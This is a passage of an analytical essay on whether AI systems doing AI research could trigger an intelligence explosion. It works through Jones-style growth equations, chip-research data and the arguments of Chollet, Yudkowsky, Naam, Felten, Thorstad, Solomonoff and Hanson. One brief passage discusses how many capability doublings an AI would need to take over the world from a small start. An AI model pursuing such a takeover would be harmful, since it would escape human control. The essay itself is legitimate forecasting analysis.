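Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the Bloom study, questions why progress should be measured by percentage improvement, the measure by which ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, to about three million times its starting level. Researchers at the end were therefore adding, per person, some 170,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as researchers at the start. Measured by transistors added rather than percentage growth, ideas for better chips became far easier to find. The objection is weaker for the whole economy because, as Jones notes, with a β of 3 even one extra unit of productivity takes more research than it used to.

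This disagreement doesn't affect the explosion condition, because the condition compares improvements with the research effort they supply, and changing the scale for technology changes both sides of that comparison. For example, if chip density is measured by its square root, r for chips falls from 5 to 2.5. But a given step on the new scale represents a larger gain in density, and therefore in the research those chips can do, which cancels out the fall in r.

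A more serious problem is that the study measures research effort by spending. Chip designers today use design software that runs on modern computers, so a dollar of research may accomplish far more than it did in 1971, even after adjusting for wages. If so, effective research effort grew faster than 6.7 percent a year, and the true r is lower. If better tools added another 5 percent a year, for instance, effort would have grown by 11.7 percent a year and r would be about 3, still well above one. To bring r for chips down to one, tools would have had to make each dollar of research go about 28 percent further every year for four decades.

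The Bloom figures measure transistor density, whereas the amount of research AI can do in a feedback loop depends on how much useful computing each dollar of chips provides. Density and computing per dollar have usually moved together, but not exactly, and they may not move at the same rate in future.

### When AI does only part of the research

The cases so far assume that AI does either all of the research or none of it. Jones considers the cases in between by treating research as a long list of tasks, of which machines do a share α and people do the rest. Total research effort is a weighted product of the inputs to all the tasks, so 1 percent more machines raises it by α percent, and a lot of machine work on some tasks can partly make up for too little human work on others.

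In Jones's model, better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy buys proportionally more machines. A 1 percent improvement in technology therefore raises research effort by α percent, and with λ equal to one it speeds up progress by the same amount. Greater difficulty slows progress by β percent. While α is less than β, growth settles at a steady rate:

growth rate of A = growth rate of the number of people ÷ (β − α)

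Suppose the population grows by 1 percent a year and β is two thirds, the value Jones uses as an illustration. Technology then grows by 1.5 percent a year with no automation, 3 percent when machines do a third of the research tasks, 6 percent when they do half, and 15 percent when they do 60 percent. Once they do two thirds, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. People still do a third of the tasks at that point, so an explosion in this model does not require full automation.

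Jones raises a difficulty with this result. Scientists have been automating research for more than a century, with microscopes, lasers, computers and the internet, yet growth in the United States has not sped up. Jones allows that growth might have slowed without this automation, but the model is at least incomplete. One repair is to assume that tasks substitute for one another less easily, so that the work people still do holds back everything else. The disagreement over bottlenecks is mainly about how much it holds back.

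### A sentence that seems to contradict all this

In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek extend Jones's approach to several technologies at once. They state early on that diminishing returns prevent an explosion. If "diminishing returns" had its ordinary meaning here, the statement would contradict the left-hand column of the table of doubling times, where growth explodes even though returns diminish.

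Growth can accelerate although returns diminish because "diminishing returns" can mean different things. The working paper opens with an equation in which a technology's improvement depends only on its own level. Research effort doesn't appear separately because the equation already includes the whole loop from better technology to more research and back to better technology. In the notation used here, that equation's exponent is 1 + λ − β. "Diminishing returns" in this equation means that the exponent is below one, so λ is less than β.

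For a loop with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2. Returns to research effort diminish, but returns around the whole loop increase. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and both diminish. Diminishing returns around the whole loop prevent an explosion in a single technology, almost by definition. But evidence about research effort alone, such as the eighteenfold rise in chip researchers, isn't enough to conclude that an explosion is impossible, because returns around the whole loop could still be increasing.

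### Fields that speed each other up

Davidson and colleagues find that two fields can drive each other to explosive growth even if each has diminishing returns in its own feedback loop. Each field has a β, which here measures how much a 1 percent improvement in the field slows its own further progress, after counting any help it gives itself. Each also has a spillover, which measures how much that improvement speeds up progress in the other field. Growth is explosive if the product of the two spillovers exceeds the product of the two β values.

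An invented example shows where the products come from. Better microscopes help chemists develop better dyes, and better dyes let microscope makers see what their instruments can do. The number of researchers is fixed, β is 1 for microscopes and 0.5 for dyes, and both spillovers are 0.8. Without spillovers from the other, each field would slow down.

Now suppose that dyes improve by x percent for every 1 percent improvement in microscopes. Progress in microscopes speeds up by 0.8x percent because of the better dyes and slows down by 1 percent because of greater difficulty, so it accelerates if x is above 1.25. Progress in dyes speeds up by 0.8 percent and slows down by 0.5x percent, so it accelerates if x is below 1.6. Both fields therefore accelerate if x is between 1.25 and 1.6. The value of x moves into this range without any planning, because the field that falls behind gets more help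 than it gives, and it settles at about 1.38.

With spillovers of 0.7 instead of 0.8, x would have to be above 1.43 for microscopes to accelerate and below 1.4 for dyes to accelerate, so no value of x works for both. Comparing the products gives the same result, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 is more than 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 is less.

### Software, chips and economic output

AI research has a connection of this kind. The amount of work AI systems can do depends on the efficiency of their software and the quality and number of their chips. Better software therefore helps researchers design chips, and better chips help them write software.

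Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does in both fields, with people doing the rest and their number fixed. As in Jones's model, 1 percent more AI work raises research effort by f percent. Take λ to be one. Progress in software then speeds up by f percent when chips get 1 percent better, and the same is true in the other direction, so both spillovers equal f. Each field also helps itself by f percent, which reduces its own β by that amount. If neither field could explode alone, the condition becomes:

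f × f > (β for software − f) × (β for chips − f)

Multiplying out the right-hand side, cancelling f × f and dividing by both β values leaves a simpler condition:

f × (1/β for software + 1/β for chips) > 1

When λ is one, 1/β equals r, so an explosion requires the automated share times the sum of the two fields' r values to exceed one. A field with a low r still makes an explosion easier, because any increase it brings in the supply of AI work also benefits research in the other field.

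Economic output adds to the sum in the same way. If AI also does a share f of the work in the rest of the economy, 1 percent more AI work raises output by f percent, so the economy can buy f percent more chips, which contributes 1 to the sum. AI can also speed up research on everything else the economy uses, from machine tools to medicines, where r is about 0.32. Better general technology raises output, and some of the extra output goes into ordinary machinery, which raises output again. If machinery and other capital account for a third of output, this multiplies the effect by 1.5, so general technology contributes about 0.48.

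Davidson and colleagues give automation thresholds of 13, 17 and 20 percent. The sum produces figures of the same size from the chip and economy-wide values above, with an r of 1 for software as a round number:

| Loops that are running | Sum of contributions | Automated share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 5 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Chips and software | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1/6 = 17% |
| Chips, software and economic output | 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.48 = 7.48 | 1/7.48 = 13% |

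Other combinations would give the same rounded percentages. For example, chips and buying more chips also add up to 6, without any progress in software. But any combination with thresholds this low relies heavily on the high r for chips. If better research tools mean that r for chips is really 3, the three thresholds rise to 33, 25 and 18 percent. Without any progress in chip technology, software alone would need full automation even to reach the threshold, and software together with economic output would need about 40 percent automation.

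A figure like 17 percent is also easy to overinterpret. It applies to tasks that count equally towards research output and that AI does without human help, so an assistant that speeds up every task a little has not automated a sixth of them. The thresholds rely on Jones's assumption that abundant work on some tasks can partly replace scarce work on others. The difficulty with that assumption is more serious here, because computers may well have taken over a fifth of chip design work decades ago, yet chip progress stayed at 35 percent a year.

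Crossing a threshold would also not feel like an explosion at first. With only the chip loop running and AI doing 25 percent of the research, λ times f exceeds β by just 0.05. Growth then meets the definition of explosive, but each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. The doubling time would halve only after about 20 doublings, which is a millionfold improvement.

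## Arguments that diminishing returns rule out an explosion

Sceptics who use diminishing returns to rule out an explosion once AI does the research on AI software have to show that r is one or lower, or that research effort would rise less than in proportion to the technology level. Some well-known sceptics don't try to show either, because they are arguing about something else. Others have modelled a self-improving machine, and most of their models are simple enough to check by hand.

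### The complexity brake

In a 2011 article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. Kurzweil had forecast that the twenty-first century would bring as much progress as 20,000 years at the then-current rate. Allen and Greaves replied that a "complexity brake" slows science. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, understanding the structure of the brain, which is "getting harder as we learn more" because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

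*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must either understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, which the complexity brake makes unlikely.

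All of this happens before any machine can take over the research, so the argument leaves out feedback, which hasn't started yet. It therefore bears on when an explosion might begin but not on r afterwards. Allen and Greaves seem to agree. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they suppose that such a singularity "might one day occur" and say only that it is a very long way off. Developers have since taken the from-scratch route, training large neural networks without waiting for neuroscience.

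### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, argues from the history of science. The argument appears in an essay of 2012 and again in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017), and it goes roughly like this:

1. Science already improves itself. Computers and the internet came out of research, and researchers now work faster because of them.
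2. The effort that goes into science has grown exponentially.
3. Scientific progress has nevertheless been linear.
4. So a self-improving AI would make linear progress at best.

In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) estimates that the number of scientists grew tenfold every fifty years during the twentieth century. Yet Chollet judges that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. In a later AI Podcast interview, titled *François Chollet*, Chollet cites the physicist Michael Nielsen's attempt to rate discoveries by significance and says that significant discoveries have not become more frequent. Chollet adds that the comparison with science is not a mathematical proof.

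This argument depends mainly on progress being linear, and whether it is linear depends on a unit that nobody has defined. Suppose physicists rate the discoveries of two half-centuries as equally important. Each half-century may have added the same amount to what people can do. In that case exponential effort produced linear progress, r falls towards zero over time, and Chollet's conclusion follows. But the ratings would be just as flat if each half-century had multiplied what people can do by the same factor, which would make progress exponential.

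If progress was exponential, its rate matters. The table compares two imaginary fields in which research effort grows by 5 percent a year. The last row shows the case where AI takes over the research and λ is one.

| | Technology grows 3% a year | Technology grows 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in research effort | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Progress per unit of effort | falls by about 5% a year | falls by about 5% a year |
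| r | 3/5 = 0.6 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| Each doubling after AI takes over | 59% more time than the last | 11% less time than the last |

Handing the research to AI would slow the first field down and set off an explosion in the second, even though research productivity falls equally fast in both. Both fields need ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace, so a sceptic could cite either one as a case where exponentially growing effort produced no acceleration.

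Science is also a flawed test of self-improvement. Chollet is right that scientific progress helps produce more of it, but, as with computer chips, most of the growth in effort came from larger populations and budgets rather than from this feedback loop. His argument therefore draws a conclusion about a strong feedback loop from a first premise that is true of a weak one.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). The reply addresses only Chollet's arguments, and Yudkowsky says at the start that it doesn't try to make the whole case for an explosion.

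Yudkowsky's most effective passage answers Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, because other parts of the system always get in the way. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output does grow this way, since people keep finding ways around whatever is in short supply. The counterexample works, but it does little to support the case for an explosion, because growth by a constant percentage isn't explosive.

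Two other replies to Chollet go further on this point. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, argues that science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress, as when quantum physics helps engineers build computers and computers help physicists. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, points to output per person, which has also curved upwards over the last five centuries. Dividing by population removes the effect of having more people, but not the effect of a growing share of them doing research, so we can't tell from output per person how much of the growth came from feedback.

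Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but attributes this to human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", which he says a single unified agent would not do. If that is right, r may be higher than the raw figures imply. In the field in the left-hand column above, effort grows by 5 percent a year and technology by 3 percent, so r is 0.6. If growing waste cancels 2 of those 5 percentage points, effective effort grows by only 3 percent a year and r is 1.0. But Yudkowsky offers no measurement of the waste, so the argument is a reason to doubt low estimates of r but not yet a reason to believe a high one.

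Chollet also argues that civilisation's self-improving loop has run for a long time, and that better brains would change it no more than earlier tools did. Yudkowsky replies that positive feedback loops differ enormously in speed, and gives a nuclear weapon as an example. This is a good answer to the inference that a new loop must be as slow as an old one, but a loop's speed is separate from its strength. A chain reaction dies out if each fission sets off fewer than one more on average, however fast the neutrons travel.

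### Friction between researchers

Chollet's remarks about friction are a separate argument, and I think the better one would survive even if science had grown exponentially.

As a field grows, its researchers spend more effort communicating with one another. Newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, so they specialise more narrowly. The remaining experiments also need more expensive equipment, because earlier researchers have already run the cheap ones. In Jones's equation, the extra communication lowers λ, while longer training and more expensive experiments raise β.

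Yudkowsky's answer is strongest on training. Every person has to start learning from nothing, whereas developers can copy what one AI system has learned to all the others. Even Thorstad, a sceptic, accepts that research productivity is falling partly because researchers have to master a large stock of knowledge, and that artificial agents are good at doing so. However, copying knowledge does not make experiments cheaper.

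On communication, Yudkowsky recalls a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had coordinated their moves in an online forum. Crivello similarly cites 1.2 million people who jointly took 394 hours to finish a Pokémon game that one child can finish in about 25. Both examples show how poorly large groups coordinate. They favour an explosion if better software produces a single more able researcher. But if it mostly produces more copies of the same researcher, the copies are like the large groups in these examples, and the examples support Chollet unless the copies coordinate much better than people do.

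Yudkowsky concedes considerable friction. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had the same computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. If thinking speed counts as research effort, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is roughly 50. An explosion would then require β to be below 0.57. Friction therefore makes this condition harder to meet but does not rule out an explosion. If r is estimated from the record of human research, it already includes the friction in that research, so r would rise if AI removed any of it.

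### Naam's quadratic difficulty

The writer Ramez Naam made a more mathematical argument in two essays, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet chemists still struggle to simulate molecules. Even the fastest methods need four times as much computing for a problem twice as large. If designing intelligence scales the same way, Naam reasons, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

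The figure of 70 percent comes from a mistake. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, Naam has the AI's doubled effort produce an intelligence of √2, or 1.41, which is about 70 percent of 2. But by assumption, the team's effort had already produced an intelligence of 2. If the AI works for as long as the team did, it puts in twice the effort and produces √2 times the team's result, or 2.83, so its successor is 41 percent more intelligent than it is.

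Later generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. Naam is therefore right that it converges, though to a level well above the first AI. But the limit exists only if each machine designs its successor from scratch. If each one builds on the work already done, a machine twice as intelligent works twice as fast, but each further unit of intelligence takes twice as much effort, so intelligence grows linearly without limit, which corresponds to an r of 0.5.

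Naam's second essay generalises the point by arguing that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so research effort is proportional to intelligence. If the total effort needed to reach a level of intelligence grows as that level to the power p, then r is 1/p, and growth is explosive when p is below one. Naam's claim holds for every p above one but fails for powers below one, which are also non-linear, and in computer chips p was about 0.2.

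The outcome therefore depends on p, and chemistry is a doubtful guide to it, because simulating a larger molecule means running a known method on a bigger problem, while improving AI largely means finding a better method. Gwern adds that formal results about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while approximate answers can take far less computation. For example, programs that search for the shortest route through many cities have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. This undermines the step from "computationally hard" to "practically out of reach", but it doesn't supply a value for p either.

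### Chollet's model of a self-improving AI

Chollet's 2012 essay also contains a two-part model. The first part simulates a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 units of effort each and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that discovery gets exponentially harder.

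The second researcher adds 61 percent less impact than the first, and the third adds 21 percent less than the second. These figures fit a slower decline than an exponential one, which would be by the same percentage each time. Total impact grows as the square root of total effort. Starting from the first researcher's 801, this rule predicts totals of 1,133 for two researchers and 1,387 for three, and the simulated totals are 1,111 and 1,357. The rule holds because researchers start with the discoveries that offer the most impact per unit of effort. While plenty of discoveries remain, accepting half as much impact per unit of effort doubles the total impact available and quadruples the total effort required.

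For the second part, Chollet imagines an AI that studies AI and builds every finding into itself. Each discovery speeds up the next, so the model includes feedback. But the impact of discoveries shrinks by a constant factor. If each has half the impact of the last, their total impact can never exceed twice that of the first. The AI's speed levels off while the impact of its discoveries keeps shrinking, so progress slows toward zero.

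That result follows from the premises, which already include a ceiling. Chollet defends the ceiling by saying that "there is only so much that one can discover about intelligence". That may be true, but the simulation gives a different result for the period before discoveries run low. Under the square-root rule, an AI with four times the knowledge works four times as fast and gets a quarter as much from each unit of effort. Its progress is therefore steady, as in the corrected version of Naam's model, and r is again 0.5. Chollet also accepts that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries remain. The length of that first period matters to anyone worried about the next thousandfold improvement, but the model has no data on it.

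### Felten's argument from chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten set out a different model in a series of blog posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) in January 2018. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* argues only that growth won't literally become infinite, which few people dispute. The second Princeton CITP post contains the argument from diminishing returns:

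1. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line.
2. Designing machines may be like playing chess, so that performance at design rises only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence.
3. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm.
4. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than linear.

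The last step is valid. The rate of increase of T log T is log T + 1, and the logarithm of T log T is log T + log log T. For large T the ratio of the two is close to 1, as the equation requires. If the constant is 1 and the logarithm is natural, intelligence takes 137 units of time to go from 1,000 to 2,000, another 251 to reach 4,000, and another 461 to reach 8,000. Each doubling takes more than 1.8 times as long as the one before. The closest case of Jones's equation with λ = 1 has β = 2, so r is again about 0.5.

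Felten's argument includes feedback, since intelligence determines its own growth. Its weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Elo is a logarithmic scale, and a straight line on it shows how a program's rating responds to computing power, but not how much better the next machine will be when its designer's rating rises by a point. In all three rows below, design performance rises with the logarithm of intelligence, I. The rows differ in how much each point of performance improves the next machine.

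| What one more point of design performance adds | Growth of I per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of units to yearly progress | proportional to log I | Felten's T log T |
| A fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate | proportional to I × log I | Faster than exponential |
| A fixed percentage to yearly progress | proportional to I^k | Explosive if k is above one |

The middle row describes the savings account whose interest rate rises by 7 percentage points with every doubling. In the bottom row, design points work like Elo points in chess, and k depends on how much each point multiplies progress. The chess record gives no reason to favour the top row over the other two.

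In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten considers the objection that exponentiating Elo gives a scale, "ExpElo", that makes the same predictions but shows exponential progress. Felten agrees that the two scales are mathematically equivalent, but prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and because the US Chess Federation's classes of players are evenly spaced on it, 200 points apart. Those are sensible reasons for using Elo to describe chess players, but analyzing a feedback loop requires measuring how much AI progress a designer produces in a month, and chess conventions can't determine that. A later post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, describes measuring intelligence numerically as "fraught with complexity". The warning is aimed at claims that intelligence is growing exponentially, but it applies equally to claims that it is growing linearly.

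Felten has another reason to expect chess ratings to flatten, and it applies on either scale. Suppose a player errs on 1 percent of moves and a game lasts fifty moves. On Felten's simplified count, the player makes no mistakes in half of all games and draws those against a perfect opponent, scoring at least 25 percent overall. A player who scores 25 percent is rated about 200 points below the opponent, so even perfect play has a finite rating. Felten cites an estimate of around 3600 for that rating, at a time when the best programs were rated perhaps 3400 to 3500. But chess has a best possible result from every position, and the argument applies to AI design only if current designs are similarly close to the best possible.

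Felten's conclusion is more modest than the model. Felten says "we can't know for sure" whether machine design resembles chess, but finds it very plausible because of complexity theory. Felten is right that the possibility alone casts doubt on Good's word "unquestionably". Felten adds that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

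Thorstad develops that last point into the most careful sceptical case. Its two premises about diminishing returns are that good ideas become harder to find and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power put into it.

Thorstad supports the first premise with evidence from farming as well as drugs and chips. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar produced only about half as much growth. Thorstad also says that even a mild decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

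The premise is well supported, but the remark about compounding covers only one of the two effects that compound. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, growing difficulty has slowed progress by a factor of 4 by the time software is a thousand times better. But if AI does the research, effort has also risen a thousandfold, which speeds progress up by a factor of 63. Over many cycles, a small gap between the two effects becomes a large one, whichever effect is stronger.

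A similar problem affects Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. He supports this with Moore's law, supposing that the effort behind it was roughly constant. Thorstad rightly objects that the effort behind each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold, but then infers that the recalcitrance of hardware rose too. By Bostrom's definition it fell, because each added transistor took far less effort late in the period than early on. Correcting Bostrom's assumption changes the growth rate from the square of intelligence to about its 1.8th power, which is still explosive.

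Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends heavily on the other premise, that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. Thorstad cites a survey in which Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would now be 33 million times as intelligent as in 1972, and few people would say that they are.

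Some of this evidence has the same problem as Elo ratings. More importantly, a feedback loop does not require the proportionality that Thorstad disputes. Even if more efficient software made no system more intelligent, developers could still run more copies on the same chips. Thorstad's premise casts doubt on the idea that each researcher would also get much better. That would be decisive if the remaining discoveries required a cleverer researcher and could not be made by any number of duller ones. Chollet seems to have moved towards a related view, since the blog Noahpinion lists him among those who suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

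The two premises do establish that nobody may take an explosion for granted. Thorstad makes this point well against Chalmers, who supports the proportionality thesis by comparing the computer pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argues that a small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of a field, when the easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for designing machines, which many equally intelligent people of Turing's day lacked.

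Thorstad not only demands evidence but also argues that extraordinary claims start with a low probability, and that an explosion carrying machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice is an extraordinary claim. How low that probability should be depends partly on how unusual accelerating growth is. Felten thought that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment on Felten's post that human population and output had done so over the long run, though the ancient figures are poor. Thorstad also says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. The premises about diminishing returns don't support a claim that strong, because they are compatible with values of r both above and below one.

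Defenders have since tried to supply the missing argument. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* first argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to their work, which experts still disagree about. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the disagreement to flawed data and models and calls for experiments to replace them.

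## Arguments that feedback guarantees an explosion

The opposite mistake is to conclude that growth must run away just because AI would be improving AI. Good came close to making it when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Most later defenders saw that the argument needs another premise besides feedback. Several of them gave little argument for the premise they added, which was that a fixed number of researchers can improve computers by the same percentage every year.

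### Solomonoff's model

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an early model of the process. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), the price of computing halves every four years because a community of computer scientists works on it. If artificial scientists double the size of that community, the price halves every two years instead. Cheaper computing then buys more artificial scientists, who bring the price down faster still. In the notation used here:

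rate of increase in R = m × A

percentage growth rate of A = 17.3% a year × R

A is the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the combined research effort of people and machines, with the human community's effort set to 1. The 17.3 percent figure makes A double every four years while R stays at 1. m is yearly spending on new artificial scientists. At the starting price, an m of 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year.

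Solomonoff expected that after forty years of falling prices, machines equal to ten thousand scientists would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year then makes m equal to 0.1, and both R and A become infinite after about 11 years. Cutting the budget to $1 million a year only delays this to about 21 years. Most of the growth comes near the end. With the $10 million budget, research effort reaches ten times the human level about 14 months before R and A become infinite, and a hundred times about six weeks before.

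Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and predicted only that research effort would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also identified the weak point as the assumption that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

In Jones's terms, the model has a λ of 1 and a β of zero, so r has no finite value. The community of scientists never has to grow to keep the price of computing power halving every four years. In reality, each doubling of chip density came to need 18 times as many researchers. If the loop and the budget stay the same but β is 0.2, roughly the value for chips, the model reaches infinity after about 15 years instead of 11. If β is 1, it never reaches infinity, and computing power per dollar settles into doubling every 5.3 years, which is slower than at the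 start.

A shorter version of the argument, which Chalmers quotes, comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Computing speed doubles every two years of the researchers' own time. Once the researchers are AI systems running on the improved computers, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that six months, then three. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. This argument also assumes a β of zero, because each doubling takes the researchers as much work as the last. By 2008, Yudkowsky found the essay's question of what happens when computers do the research "horrifyingly naive".

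### "Flatline or blow up"

That remark comes from a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky did not claim there that every feedback loop explodes. A compiler, which translates other programs and speeds them up, can be run on itself, but it might become 50 percent faster once and never improve again. Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped making progress.

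Yudkowsky claimed that self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up". A moderate outcome would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

Yudkowsky compares the research loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.9994 new ones on average and grows exponentially if it produces 1.0006. But a neutron is used up when it splits an atom, while an AI researcher keeps working after a discovery and the discovery stays available. A research loop can therefore be too weak to explode and still produce growth without limit.

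Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.7, so that r is about 0.86. The exponent in the equation for the whole loop, 1 + λ − β, is then 0.9. If A starts at 1 and improves at a rate of A^0.9 per year, the solution is:

A = (1 + t/10)^10

Growth follows the tenth power of time, which is neither flat nor explosive. The table compares this case with others in which AI also does all the research and the first doubling also takes a year.

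| Exponent on A | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First thousandfold improvement | Next thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% more time | 75 years | 2,400 years |
| 0.8 | 15% more time | 20 years | 81 years |
| 0.9 | 7% more time | 14 years | 28 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7% less time | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 5.8 years | 1.4 years |
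| 1.5 | 29% less time | 3.3 years | 5 weeks |

The keyhole is narrow only if "moderate" means exactly exponential growth, which requires an exponent of exactly 1. For exponents between 0.8 and 1.2, the first thousandfold improvement takes between about 6 and 20 years, and none of those outcomes is a flatline. These times differ much more for the next thousandfold improvement. Yudkowsky's dichotomy therefore reasonably describes where a loop ends up if its exponent stays the same for long enough, but it is a poor guide to the first thousandfold improvement.

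Yudkowsky also expected an extreme outcome because of how fast processors run. At two billion steps a second, a processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, so the timescales that people find moderate cover only a small part of the range of possible timescales. This argument is about how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which r does not determine. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity requires the time per cycle to shrink rapidly towards zero.

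### Turning a research curve into a loop

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) explains how feedback is supposed to change a growth curve. Yudkowsky takes the progress researchers have made over time and considers how it would change if they ran on the machines they were improving. He imagines that all of Intel's engineers are simulated people running on Intel's latest chips. Chip speed doubles every eighteen months of the engineers' time, so after the first doubling, the next takes only nine calendar months. Yudkowsky calls the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and uses it only to show what strong feedback can do.

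The same method works for other curves, but the result depends on the curve. When β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers does not produce exponential progress. If λ is 1, the technology level eventually grows as time to the power r. If the researchers run on the machines they improve, the speed at which they experience time grows as their elapsed subjective time to the power r, which is explosive only if r is above one. Yudkowsky's example uses an exponential curve, which assumes that a fixed group of engineers could produce the historical record of progress, but no fixed group did.

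In the comments, Hanson objects that in some loops each factor encourages the next without any acceleration. Yudkowsky accepts that such a loop does not necessarily take off.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson made the same point with a real case. In 1962, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968, his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. The team had feedback and a long lead, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions had sped up the team's engineering too little to bring about the next round of inventions. That explanation is plausible, and it implies that the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is.

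Hanson added that economies are full of such loops. Dozens of factors usually develop together, with several speeding one another up, and the result is nearly always exponential growth. A model that keeps two factors and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily produce infinite growth. For a real explosion, the loop would have to be much stronger than the effects that weaken it.

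Hanson counts only three jumps to a much higher growth rate, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thinks each happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations. Between the jumps, most of the value came from many small innovations by many different people. Hanson compares a mind to a city. New York works well because people got many details right, and no deep theory of cities would let a planner build a vastly better one from scratch. Even twenty brilliant insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would improve it only about a millionfold, and Hanson guessed that taking over the world from a small start would need about sixty doublings, not twenty.

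Much of this addresses a narrower question than whether an explosion would happen. The main disagreement was about whether a single project could leave the rest of the world behind within weeks. Hanson thought the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly, and that the world economy might one day grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than it does now.

The point about small innovations matters most for a single laboratory. Suppose its own AI accounts for a quarter of the effort behind its progress and the rest comes from outside. A 1 percent better system then adds only 0.25 percent to that effort, so r must exceed 4 for the laboratory's growth to be explosive. For the whole industry, most of those outside contributions are part of the feedback loop, so the threshold for r falls back towards 1.

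Hanson's history is good evidence that feedback does not guarantee runaway growth, but weaker evidence that strong feedback would also produce exponential growth. When people supply most of the research effort and their number grows steadily, Jones's equation predicts exponential growth whether r is above or below one.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

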